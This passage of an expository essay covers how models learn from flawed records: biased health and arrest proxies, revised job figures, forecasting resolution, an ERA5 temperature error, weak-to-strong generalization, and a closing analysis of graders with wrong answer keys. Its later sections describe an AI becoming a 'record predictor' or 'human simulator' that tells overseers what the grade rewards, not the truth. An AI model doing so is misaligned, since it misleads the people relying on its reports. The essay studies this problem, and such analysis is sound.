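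A count of diagnosed illnesses is also a record, and it may miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor, which would make the true gap larger. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings, which depend less on a doctor's diagnosis, also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score.

The researchers trained new models on the same inputs but different targets to see how much the choice of record mattered. The table compares the 3% of patients that two of these models ranked highest.

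| What the model learned to predict | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of care | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Number of chronic conditions that flare up | 12.1% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Yet each model predicted the other's target reasonably well, so comparing their accuracy alone would have revealed little of this difference.

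The researchers also simulated a programme without the gap by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which would not be available to any model in advance, so a model trained on a better target might not raise the share as much.

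The software's makers had a reason to predict costs, since the programme was partly meant to save money. The bills were a good record of the right quantity for a hospital that wanted to find its most expensive patients.

### A radiologist's grade and a painful knee

Doctors often describe knee arthritis with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which a radiologist assigns from an X-ray on a scale of 0 to 4. Researchers developed the scale decades ago in white British populations. If a knee hurts badly but gets a low grade, the scale may have failed, or it may have correctly measured something other than pain.

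An arthritis grade can be seen as a record of a neighbouring quantity or as a record of severity with a systematic error, depending on whether the instrument is the radiologist alone or the radiologist and the grading scale together. A radiologist who applied the scale flawlessly would still miss any damage the scale leaves out, which suggests that the grade measures a neighbouring quantity. But doctors use the scale to judge how severe the arthritis is, and for that purpose the scale is part of the instrument and has a systematic error.

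A patient's own report of pain is also an imperfect record of knee damage, because stress or isolation can make the same damage hurt more. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain comes either from causes outside the knee or from damage that the grade misses, and surgery can help only with the damage.

Researchers tested these explanations by training a neural network to predict patients' pain scores from their knee X-rays, with the radiologists' grades only as a secondary training target. They used 25,049 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 2,877 patients. They then tested the network on another 1,295 patients, among whom Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap by only 9%, to 9.7 points, while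 adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

Pain scores worked as a training record because the network's only input was the X-ray. Among patients whose knees look alike, influences such as stress average out unless they correlate with something visible in the image. Race is an obvious concern, because a network that could infer it from an X-ray could predict more pain for Black patients without detecting any extra damage. But the actual network's predictions also tracked pain among patients of the same race, and did so better than the grade. Damage that the grade misses is therefore the more likely explanation for much of the racial gap in pain, although the researchers could not identify the features that the network used.

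The network also explained more of the racial gap when it had learned from the pain of Black patients as well as others. Trained without Black patients, it explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did. With mixed training sets of the same size, it explained 4.9 times as much on average.

The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. If doctors used the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery would rise from 11% to 22%, but the study did not test whether those patients would benefit.

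### Arrests, offences and the cost of extra information

Arrests are also hard to classify. A police database can list every arrest correctly and still leave out offences that nobody reported or solved. Arrests are a neighbouring quantity if the database is the instrument, but if the police are the instrument, a missed offence is a measurement error. Researchers take both views. Li and colleagues describe rearrest as a different construct from reoffending, while *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) treats it as reoffending observed with error.

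The gap between arrests and offences varies by place. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to more arrests of Black people who delivered drugs than of white people who did. Another study used mobile phone movements to estimate how much drivers actually sped, and found that police still issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods.

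This matters for the risk scores that US judges use when deciding whether to detain someone before trial. Developers train these scores on later arrests, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding an input can make the scores worse even when it improves the model's predictions of those arrests.

Two people have three past arrests each, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other in a lightly policed one. If living in a heavily policed area does not itself make people offend more, the first person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences to be arrested three times there. That person is therefore less likely to offend again but may be more likely to be arrested again. In that case, a model trained on arrests and given the neighbourhood will wrongly rate the first person as more dangerous.

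Zanger-Tishler and colleagues model this with linear equations. Policing and behaviour both affect arrests, and people who offended in the past tend to offend again. The table shows the equations' results when each of these links has a strength of 0.4, as in their simulation, and the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. Errors are mean squared errors, scaled so that a model that gives everyone the average score has an error of 1.00.

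| Inputs to a model trained on arrests | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting offending |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Including the neighbourhood makes the model clearly better at predicting arrests, but worse at predicting offending than a model that uses no information about the person. The model gives heavy policing a weight of +0.37, whereas the best predictor of offending would give it −0.08.

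The general rule for such linear models is to leave out an input if, once the other inputs are known, it is positively correlated with the record and negatively correlated with the wanted quantity, or the reverse. If the record's error is unrelated to the inputs, as with a thermometer that always reads half a degree too warm, no input meets this condition, and extra inputs do no harm on average.

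Applying the rule requires knowing how the input relates to the wanted quantity, which the record does not show. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also used real data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, but they had to simulate the offences. Leaving out the location improved predictions when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas offended less than others with the same age and arrest record, but worsened them when they assumed that such people offended sufficiently more. The arrest data fit both assumptions, so the study does not settle whether real risk scores should include the location.

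They had better evidence for health care because they could use a synthetic copy of Obermeyer and colleagues' data that included later illnesses. They trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 inputs and the other with only the 128 that described the patient's current health, without past costs or demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases.

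### More labels, wider gaps

More training examples can also make matters worse for some people. Li and colleagues tested this with active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people label next. Several of the methods they tried were supposed to make the model equally accurate for different groups.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to predict from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They treated income as a proxy for something like a person's economic contribution, and invented the true labels by changing randomly chosen women from "no" to "yes" until women had the same share of "yes" labels as men. They trained the model on the original income labels, starting with 10 and going up to about 200. Judged by the income labels, the model was more accurate for women than for men, and the gap narrowed as labels were added. It was less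 accurate for women when judged by the invented labels, and that gap widened. A method that used the income labels to identify and help the worse-off group would therefore have helped men.

The second experiment used real labels for 1,471 Twitter posts. Crowd workers had judged whether each post was offensive, and some were much more likely than others to misjudge posts in African American English. To create a worst case, Li and colleagues always used the label from the most biased worker who had seen the post. As the reference, they used earlier labels from workers who had been told to consider a post's context as well as its words. Once again, extra labels seemed to close the gap between dialects, but the gap grew when measured against the reference labels.

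These results are about gaps between groups. Li and colleagues do not report whether overall accuracy fell, and it may well have risen. A model trained on few labels learns little about either the intended quantity or the bias. With more labels it learns more about both, and its performance can improve for groups with good labels while getting worse for the others.

### First releases and revisions

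Official statistics also pose a problem because agencies revise them after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *The Employment Situation* (2025), reported on 3 July 2025 that US employers had added 147,000 jobs in June. On 1 August it cut the figure to 14,000, as Calculated Risk noted in *July Employment Report* (2025). *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives two later versions of the figure.

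| Version | Change in US jobs, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| First release, 3 July 2025 | +147,000 |
| Second release, 1 August 2025 | +14,000 |
| Last figure before the annual revision | −13,000 |
| After the annual revision, 11 February 2026 | −20,000 |

Suppose one forecaster had given a 90% chance that jobs would rise in June and another had given 30%. Against the first release, which showed a rise, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.49, so the first forecaster does better. Against the latest figure, which shows no rise, the same forecasts score 0.81 and 0.09, so the second forecaster does better.

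The first figure comes from a survey of employers, some of whom reply late, so the bureau revises it in each of the next two months. The survey also cannot include new businesses straight away, so the bureau uses a statistical model to account for them. Once a year, in the benchmark revision, the bureau replaces its March estimate with a nearly complete count, mostly from unemployment insurance tax records.

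The benchmark revision lowered the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of jobs for March 2025 by 862,000, or 0.5%, according to the bureau's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). The average size of the revisions over the previous ten years, ignoring sign, was 0.2%. The bureau's preliminary estimate was a cut of 911,000, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Payroll job count to be revised down by 911,000, BLS says*. The revision also cut the bureau's figure for job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000.

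There is weak evidence that the early job figures are systematically too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025) lists earlier revisions back to 2014. With 2025 included, nine of the 12 lowered the number of jobs. If increases and cuts were equally likely, at least nine cuts in 12 would occur about 7% of the time. The revisions range from an increase of 506,000 in 2022 to a cut of 862,000 in 2025. *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare*, from the American Action Forum, reports a preliminary cut of 79,000 for March 2026, with the final figure due in February 2027. If there is a lasting tendency to overcount, a model trained on the early figures will learn it. The rest of the error will act more like noise, but all the months between two benchmarks share it, so it averages out only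 over many years.

The revised figures are also imperfect, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes a benchmark revision as the difference between two separate counts, each with its own errors. The tax records directly correct only the March figure. For the months since the previous March, the bureau assumes the error built up at a steady rate, which comes to about 72,000 jobs a month for the year to March 2025. If the error instead arose all at once in the autumn, the revised monthly figures will not show it.

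For an economist who wants to know how many people have jobs, the first release is an imprecise measurement of that number, but for a trader whose contract pays out on the first release, the published figure is itself the quantity of interest and so has no error.

### How forecasting questions settle

People who write forecasting questions have to make this choice in advance. They define what counts as "yes" in the wording, name the source that will be used to decide the answer, and set the deadline at which someone will check it. *Question resolution* means settling the question by these rules.

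The question "Will US employers add more than 500,000 jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics?" resolves yes with a deadline of 31 January 2026, when the bureau's figure was 584,000, but no with a deadline of 28 February, by which time the bureau had lowered it to 181,000. Both resolutions follow the rules, even though the number of people who had jobs was the same in either case. A forecaster who understood the labour market perfectly could still get the answer wrong by overlooking the deadline.

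The wording of a question can cause disputes even when everyone can see what happened. In 2025, traders on the prediction market Polymarket bet large sums on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In late June he wore a black jacket with matching trousers to a NATO summit, and several news outlets called it a suit. Photographs showed clearly what he had worn, so traders disputed only whether it counted as a suit. The market eventually settled on "no". To forecast that result, a trader needed to know how the people who settle such disputes define a suit.

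When a language model learns from resolved questions, as Turtel and colleagues' model did, its rewards depend on the person or program that applies the resolution rules. That resolver may have habits, such as answering "no" whenever it finds no report of an event by the deadline.

Such a habit could escape notice because it changes the score very little. Suppose that 40% of the events in a set of similar questions happen on time, but news of one in ten of those events comes out only after the deadline. The resolver then records "yes" for 36% of the questions. A truthful reporter that always says 40% averages a Brier score of 0.2320, and a record predictor that always says 36% averages 0.2304.

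This advantage of 0.0016 for the record predictor would usually be too small to detect on 293 questions, the size of Turtel and colleagues' test, where its standard error is about 0.0022. On 5,120 questions, the size of their training set, the standard error falls to about 0.0005, and the advantage is about three times that. These figures are only a rough guide, because training does not compare two fixed forecasters, but they suggest that a model could learn a resolver's habit from its training questions without the test revealing it.

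Researchers do not appear to have measured whether language models learn resolvers' habits. Job figures would be convenient for testing this, because the bureau publishes both first releases and revisions. If a model trained on questions that settle by first releases kept predicting those releases when asked how many jobs employers had actually added, it would have learned the habit.

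## When a model does better than its records

Some models end up more accurate than the records they learned from. Peng and Jin's image classifier, for example, was right 85% of the time after training on data in which half the labels were random. A model tends to do better than its records when the errors are rare, have no pattern, are hard for it to represent, or conflict with what it learned elsewhere. In one case, a weather model's output revealed an error in its training data.

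### A warm patch over Ethiopia

Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a neural network, to forecast the weather using ERA5's maps for 1979 to 2017. In *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast*, Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026) set out to study the network's mistakes. They started it from ERA5's maps every six hours from 2014 to 2016, had it forecast the weather six hours later, and compared each forecast with ERA5. At 06:00 UTC on about 7% of days, GraphCast's surface temperatures over the Ethiopian Highlands were up to 5 °C colder than ERA5's. The cold patch was about 1,000 km across and centred near Addis Ababa.

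ERA5's temperature jumped on those days, although GraphCast had seemed the more likely source of the discrepancy. ECMWF's operational analysis also jumped, but the short forecasts from ECMWF's physical model, like GraphCast's, did not. Both models could have missed a brief spell of real warmth, so the researchers looked for other signs of one. Cloud, rain, evaporation and humidity were no different on those days, and temperatures in the ground and higher in the air did not show the same jumps.

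Three of the researchers, who work at ECMWF, found the cause in the timing of the station reports. A cluster of Ethiopian stations often sends no report at 06:00 UTC (9 a.m. local time) but sends one at 09:00 UTC (noon). ERA5 estimates the temperature two metres above the ground in a separate step from its main calculation. If a station has no reading for the hour, the software takes the nearest one within three hours, with later readings taking priority over earlier ones. It was therefore comparing noon temperatures with a forecast for 9 a.m.

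Usually the two differed by more than 7.5 °C, so the software rejected the reading. On mornings that warmed less, some of the noon readings passed the check and made ERA5's 9 a.m. map too warm. The region has few stations, so each reading affected a large area.

ERA5 had a systematic error even though the thermometers were accurate and nobody had tampered with the data. The error always made temperatures too high. It appeared at 06:00 UTC on 8.0% of days as early as 1980, 0.5% in 2000 and 7.2% in 2014 to 2016.

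### Why a rare error stands out and a constant one does not

GraphCast was trained on these faulty maps but did not reproduce them, and averaging can explain most of this. Suppose the records are s degrees too warm on a share p of days, and nothing in the model's inputs shows which days. A model trained on squared error learns to predict the average record, so its forecasts are p × s degrees too warm every day. The record is then (1 − p) × s degrees warmer than the forecast on a faulty day and p × s degrees colder on a sound day. The table shows these differences for an error of 3 °C, about the typical size in Ethiopia.

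| Share of days with the error | Error in every forecast | Record minus forecast, faulty days | Record minus forecast, sound days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | +0.2 °C | +2.8 °C | −0.2 °C |
| 50% | +1.5 °C | +1.5 °C | −1.5 °C |
| 93% | +2.8 °C | +0.2 °C | −2.8 °C |
| 100% | +3.0 °C | 0 °C | – |

If the error affects 7% of days, those days stand out from the forecast. At 50%, the records fall into two groups equally far from the forecast, and we cannot tell from the comparison which group is right. At 93%, the days with correct records look like the faulty ones. An error present every day, like that of the warm thermometer, becomes part of the forecast, so comparing the records with the forecast cannot reveal it.

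A rare error can also go unnoticed if the model can predict it. If the Ethiopian stations had reported late only on Fridays, and the model's inputs had included the day of the week, the model would have learned to forecast warm Fridays.

GraphCast's remaining bias is about what averaging the error over all days would produce. On days without the error, its 06:00 forecasts for the region were 0.14 °C too warm. Across the five periods that Christensen and colleagues checked between 1980 and 2016, the error affected an average of 4.4% of days. At 3 °C per affected day, the predicted bias is 0.13 °C. The close match may be partly luck because biases of this size are common in other regions, although only 1.2% of comparable land areas had a larger warm bias.

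Christensen and colleagues see a hint that GraphCast could identify the faulty maps as inconsistent with the rest of the weather. Their reason is that the error was more likely on days with a smaller temperature range, so it was not purely random. The small bias is weak evidence that GraphCast could do this, because averaging alone would explain the bias. Forecasts that started from a faulty map are more informative. Their starting temperatures were typically about 3 °C too warm, but six hours later they differed from other forecasts by only about 0.1 °C on average. In these cases the error was in the input, but the record that GraphCast had learned to match was usually sound. Training therefore penalised reliance on the faulty temperature, as it did for the models that predicted deaths from oximeter readings.

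The researchers warn that other emulators may not do as well. They expect a model trained on data with intermittent errors to either reproduce the errors or hedge against them by shifting its forecasts towards the average. They suggest giving less weight in training to maps for which ERA5's own uncertainty estimates are high. This would have helped only partly in Addis Ababa, because the estimates there were higher on days with large errors but only about half the size of the errors.

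### Students that outperform their teachers

GraphCast had many accurate maps of Ethiopia for every faulty one. The problem is harder when the labels are wrong wherever a question is too difficult for the labeler. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* because people may one day have to train models more capable than themselves.

They used a small language model in place of the people. After training this "teacher" on correct answers, they had it label new examples and trained a larger "student" model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Weak-to-strong generalization means that the student becomes more accurate than its teacher. The researchers measured it by the share of the gap that the student closed:

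share recovered = (student − teacher)/(same model with correct labels − teacher)

In one of their smaller experiments, the teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier that matched 56.6% of ImageNet's labels. The student was built on DINO, a network trained on unlabeled pictures. The student scored 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on ImageNet's labels, so it recovered (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6), or about 42%, of the gap.

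The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, students recovered at least a fifth of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered from almost nothing with the smallest teachers to over 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Reward models usually recovered about 10%.

The students did copy some of their teachers' errors. Students often agreed with their teachers on more questions than the teachers got right, which is impossible without copying. For example, if a teacher is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must share the teacher's wrong answer on at least 10% of questions, a third of the teacher's errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels.

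Longer training could make the copying worse. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling. But finding the peak required correct labels, so this was not a usable method.

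Burns and colleagues got better results by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when these contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students copied fewer of the teacher's errors. The added term made little difference, or did harm, on some tasks and when the two models were close in size.

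### Same error rate, different errors

Burns and colleagues also created artificial errors to find out which kinds students copy. In one test, they trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The teacher could use only some of the features in the representation, while the student could use all of them and could therefore reproduce any answer the teacher gave. The student did little better than the teacher. When they replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

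They then combined the two kinds of error by adding random errors to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the teacher had been before they added the random errors. Training removed the random error and kept the systematic error, as expected from the algebra for the warm thermometer.

In another test, every set of labels had the same error rate, but the errors fell on different examples, such as random ones or those with the longest text. Students learned the errors on long texts much faster than they learned a real teacher's errors. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

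The most extreme test included the teacher's answer in the question, so the student could match its labels by copying. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and with the added reward for confidence it fell from about 80% to 4.6%. The student was in the same position as a weather model that receives the faulty thermometer's reading as an input and must predict that reading.

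### When copying a mistake is costly

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* was an early attempt to explain how student models correct their teachers' mistakes. Its central idea is that a student improves on its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. Suppose a teacher labels 20 similar photographs of terriers and calls three of them spaniels. A student that cannot tell those three from the rest matches the labels best by answering "terrier" every time, which corrects the mistakes. If only those three were taken indoors and the student can detect this, it matches the labels better by calling indoor terriers spaniels.

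Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, turn this idea into an exact formula for squared error and a simple class of linear students:

student's error = part of the truth it cannot represent + part of the teacher's error it can represent

Suppose the student can represent the truth fully and the teacher's mean squared error is 5. If the student can represent only 1 unit of that error, its own error is 1. If it can represent 4 units, its error is 4. A teacher's accuracy alone therefore does not determine how accurate its student will be, and a less accurate teacher can be the better choice if the student cannot learn its mistakes.

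When the student can represent the truth, its improvement over the teacher equals the average squared difference between their answers after training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) link improvement to disagreement under broader conditions. They also find that improvement is more likely when the student comes close to the average of the teachers that different training data could have produced, because averaging removes errors peculiar to one teacher.

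But a model that disagrees with its records is not always more accurate than they are. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the teachers, students and unlabelled data are identical but the truth differs. Training on the same teacher's answers lowers the mean squared error by 3 in one world and raises it by 1 in the other. As with the temperature and the thermometer's offset, telling which world is real requires information from outside the records.

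Training time can matter as much as what a student can represent. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses a very wide network, the student, that learns from a narrower one, the teacher. The student learns the main pattern in the labels first and many of the teacher's mistakes later. If training stops before it learns those mistakes, its error can be as low as about the square of the teacher's. A teacher error of 0.01, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1, could then become a student error of about 0.0001. If training continues indefinitely, the student's error becomes equal to the teacher's.

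*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports a rise and fall in performance like the one Burns and colleagues saw in language models, but in a different kind of network. When data were plentiful, the student corrected labels early in training, and further training could then make the student worse.

The improvement is smaller when a teacher's errors follow a pattern that the student can learn. According to *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student inherits the teacher's errors one for one within the part of the problem it learns, and filters out noise elsewhere. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that a student trained to match a biased teacher can keep the teacher's errors even with plenty of data.

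A mismatch between the teacher's data and the student's can also remove the benefit. *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2026) uses the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. A teacher may partly rely on the background, which fails for a cow in a desert. Suppose unusual backgrounds appear in 40% of the teacher's training pictures but only 10% of the pictures it labels for the student. If the backgrounds differ strongly enough, the student does worse than the teacher even with unlimited labels. If the two shares are equal, the student does better once it has enough labels. Tests on standard image collections supported the theory.

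Knowledge from other sources can help a student model avoid its teacher's errors. Moniri and Hassani (2025) show in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and use its own broader pretraining for harder features that the teacher cannot capture.

### Newer methods and a failed transfer

Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic returned to these experiments with newer models in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to label pairs of chatbot answers for a student model with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. A team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents then searched for better methods for five days and recovered 97%.

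One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, directly estimates how likely the teacher's label is to be wrong on each kind of pair. It bases this estimate on the teacher's confidence and the untrained student's own predictions, which it obtains for each pair in several ways. It then combines the label with the student's prediction, giving the label less weight where the teacher seems unreliable. The student trains on the combined labels, and the process repeats with the trained student's predictions.

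This works only if the student's predictions are good enough to correct the labels. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the weak preferences they obtained from the untrained model and suspect that a better way of obtaining them would help. Another of the agents' methods, which also relied heavily on the student's predictions, worked for mathematics but failed for coding, where those predictions were much worse.

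Correct labels also contributed to the 97%. The agents could not see these labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against the labels. This let them keep the methods that scored well, which someone with only the weak teacher's labels could not do.

### Why larger image classifiers copied more errors

Larger language models copied fewer errors, which seems to conflict with the ranking reversal that Northcutt and colleagues found on mislabelled ImageNet pictures, where a large network did worst and a small one did best. Both studies tested models on examples outside their training data, so memorised labels cannot explain the difference, but the experiments differed in several other ways.

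| | ImageNet classifiers | Language-model students |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the labels | Usually many passes | A few passes at most |
| Earlier learning | Often none | Extensive pretraining on text |
| Source of the errors | Search terms and people's habits | Limited ability of a smaller model |
| Choice of models | Often by score on similarly flawed labels | Measured against correct labels |

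The best-supported factor is the kind of error. Burns and colleagues kept the error rate fixed and changed only which labels were wrong, and the results varied widely. Many ImageNet errors follow visible patterns, like the feather boas labelled "quill", and a larger network may be better at learning such patterns. A small language model's mistakes may have much less of a pattern for a larger model to learn. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data.

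Training length probably contributes too, since accuracy fell late in training even in the language experiments. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the DINO students still beat AlexNet after 5 or 20 passes through its labels. Only their final layer was trained, though, which limited what they could fit.

Pretraining gives a model another source of information about the right answer. A network trained from scratch on ImageNet learns the meaning of "quill" entirely from ImageNet's labels, including the wrong ones. Pretraining may explain why the general model InternVL3.5 beat EVA-02 on ImageNet's mislabelled pictures despite scoring lower overall. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

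For years, developers have also chosen image classifiers by their scores on ImageNet's flawed labels, which favours designs that reproduce the errors, as in the school bus example. Northcutt and colleagues could not separate the effect of this selection from the other possible causes of their reversal. Burns and colleagues scored their student models against correct labels, and held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods.

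The effect of model size itself is still unexplained. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, for a given teacher, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less on chess. A clearer test, which neither set of experiments included, would be to train small and large versions of one network on the same labels, with and without pretraining, and vary the type of error and the length of training separately.

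### Will a strong enough student learn the errors?

There is a simple argument that these gains must eventually disappear. A student that is capable enough can represent everything its teacher does, including its mistakes. Given enough labels, it will learn to predict the teacher's answers instead of the truth, because that fits the labels better. Burns and colleagues accept this for unlimited data, and expect that simple training on the teacher's labels would then recover none of the gap. *weak to strong generalization* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a student must start to mimic its teacher at some point as the difference between them grows.

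One reply is that real students never have unlimited data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a linear student that has the same capacity as its teacher and trains until it fits its labels exactly. When the number of labels is limited, the student still cannot reproduce the teacher completely. A student can therefore differ from its teacher without being larger or stopping training early, but this protection against copying the teacher weakens as the number of labels grows.

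The essay adds that imitation may take much more capacity than it seems to. An old video game runs on a weak console, but a computer needs far more power to imitate the console exactly. Similarly, a student might understand every idea its teacher uses without being able to predict how the teacher will combine them. The essay compares such a student to someone reading a textbook full of misprints, who cannot predict the misprints and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. But this difficulty only raises the capacity a student needs before it can mimic its teacher.

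The essay proposes a different reply, which is to limit the total evidence the student takes from the labels. In ordinary training, each new label adds evidence, so a million labels from a poor teacher can outweigh everything the student learned before. Suppose a student thinks the odds are 10 to 1 against a claim, and each label supporting the claim doubles the odds in its favour. After ten labels, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the first label instead multiplies the odds by 2, the next by √2, the next by the square root of that, and so on, all the labels together can multiply them by at most 4. The odds against the claim then never fall below 2.5 to 1, however many labels there are.

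Such a limit keeps the student from imitating the teacher indefinitely, but it also keeps the student from learning much when the teacher is right. Someone has to decide how far to trust the teacher, and that can't be determined from the labels. The essay leaves the mathematics unfinished and concedes that the proposal offers no extra hope of exceeding human performance.

The experiments with language models may also make the problem look easier than it will be when people are the teachers. Little in GPT-4's training data would have taught it how a much smaller model makes mistakes, but such data contain huge amounts of human writing. Burns and colleagues therefore expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say. Human errors may be among the easiest for those models to copy.

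## Grading a reporter that knows more than the record

If future models can predict people's mistakes, a grade based on people's answers may reward the models for repeating them. The argument has four premises:

1. The record is wrong in ways that the model can predict.
2. The grade rewards agreement with the record.
3. The model can represent both the measured quantity and the record.
4. Training, or the choice between finished models, favours the higher grade.

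If all four conditions hold, the record predictor beats the truthful reporter. The argument doesn't assume tampering or a wish to deceive, so it applies to records with innocent errors. The model must be capable, though, because one that can't distinguish the air temperature from the logged temperature has no more accurate answer to give.

### From the intended policy to the direct translator

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a 2021 post, Paul Christiano imagined training an AI both to make money for its owner and to answer the owner's questions about the world, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 to the owner's account. The owner would train it on questions that people can answer reliably and hope that it would be just as honest about harder ones.

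Christiano called honest answering the "intended policy". The alternative, the "instrumental policy", is to give whatever answer gets a low training loss. The two look the same until people ask a question they could not have answered themselves.

He gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. If the training answers contain predictable errors, the instrumental policy can reproduce them and get a lower loss than an honest policy. Even if they contain none, an AI that already predicts people for its main job could reuse that ability to answer questions. Honest answers may instead need a new mechanism for putting its knowledge into ordinary language.

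Later that year, Christiano and colleagues named the two reporters in their diamond vault example the *direct translator* and the *human simulator*. They pictured the AI's knowledge and a person's knowledge as two networks of linked facts. The AI's network might list what is at every point in space, while the person's has one entry for where the diamond is. The direct translator finds the diamond in the AI's list and enters its location in the person's network. The human simulator starts from what the person would see, including the video the AI expects, and fills in the entry as the person would.

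A direct translator is a truthful reporter, and a human simulator is a record predictor whose records are human judgments. When the records come from a thermometer, there is no person to simulate, but the incentive to predict the record is the same.

Christiano and colleagues concede that, in a sense, avoiding the problem requires "zero systematic error". They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected this to cause trouble with sufficiently powerful AI because the best explanation of a set of labels always includes the person who assigned them. They are more hopeful and list several ways to remove or tolerate errors.

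### Two worked examples

On the warm thermometer's log, the truthful reporter's mean squared error is 4.25 and the record predictor's is 4.00. How many readings does it take for that difference to show? If b is the thermometer's offset and e is the random part of a reading, the truthful reporter's penalty exceeds the record predictor's by

(b + e)² − e² = b² + 2be

With b = 0.5 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C for e, this difference has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2. Its average over n readings has a standard error of 2/√n. At n = 256 the standard error is 0.125, half the mean, and the record predictor has the better average about 98% of the time. Hourly readings reach that number in under 11 days. It would take longer at a real station, because neighbouring hours have similar weather, so their errors are correlated.

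Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 50 of them. A reporter that answers every question correctly scores 950. Another reporter misses 19 (2%) of the 950 questions with correct keys but gives the key's wrong answer on 40 of the others, so it scores 971.

| | Perfect reporter | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 950 sound keys | 950 | 931 |
| Matches on the 50 wrong keys | 0 | 40 |
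| Score | 950 | 971 |
| Questions it actually gets right | 1,000 | At most 941 |

The rival could miss as many as 40 of the sound questions, or 4.2%, and still match the perfect reporter's score. The usual statistics would also support the rival's lead. The two get different marks on 59 questions, with the rival marked correct on 40 and the perfect reporter on 19. If they were equally good at matching the key, a lead of 21 would be 2.7 standard errors from zero. A developer would therefore conclude that the rival is better, although it is better only at predicting the key.

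### Wrong keys in current tests

The most closely audited exam is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by nearly 1,000 experts. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models had scored above 90% on older tests such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the new questions as "precise and unambiguous".

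An audit by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), *HLE-Verified*, found otherwise. They had experts check every question, answer and worked solution, and compared the answer keys with repeated attempts by several models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. These counts overstate the damage to grading, because some of the repaired questions had flaws only in the worked solution, which does not affect scores.

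The models' scores before and after the repairs are more informative. The table covers text-only questions, and "changed" means the auditors altered the question or its key.

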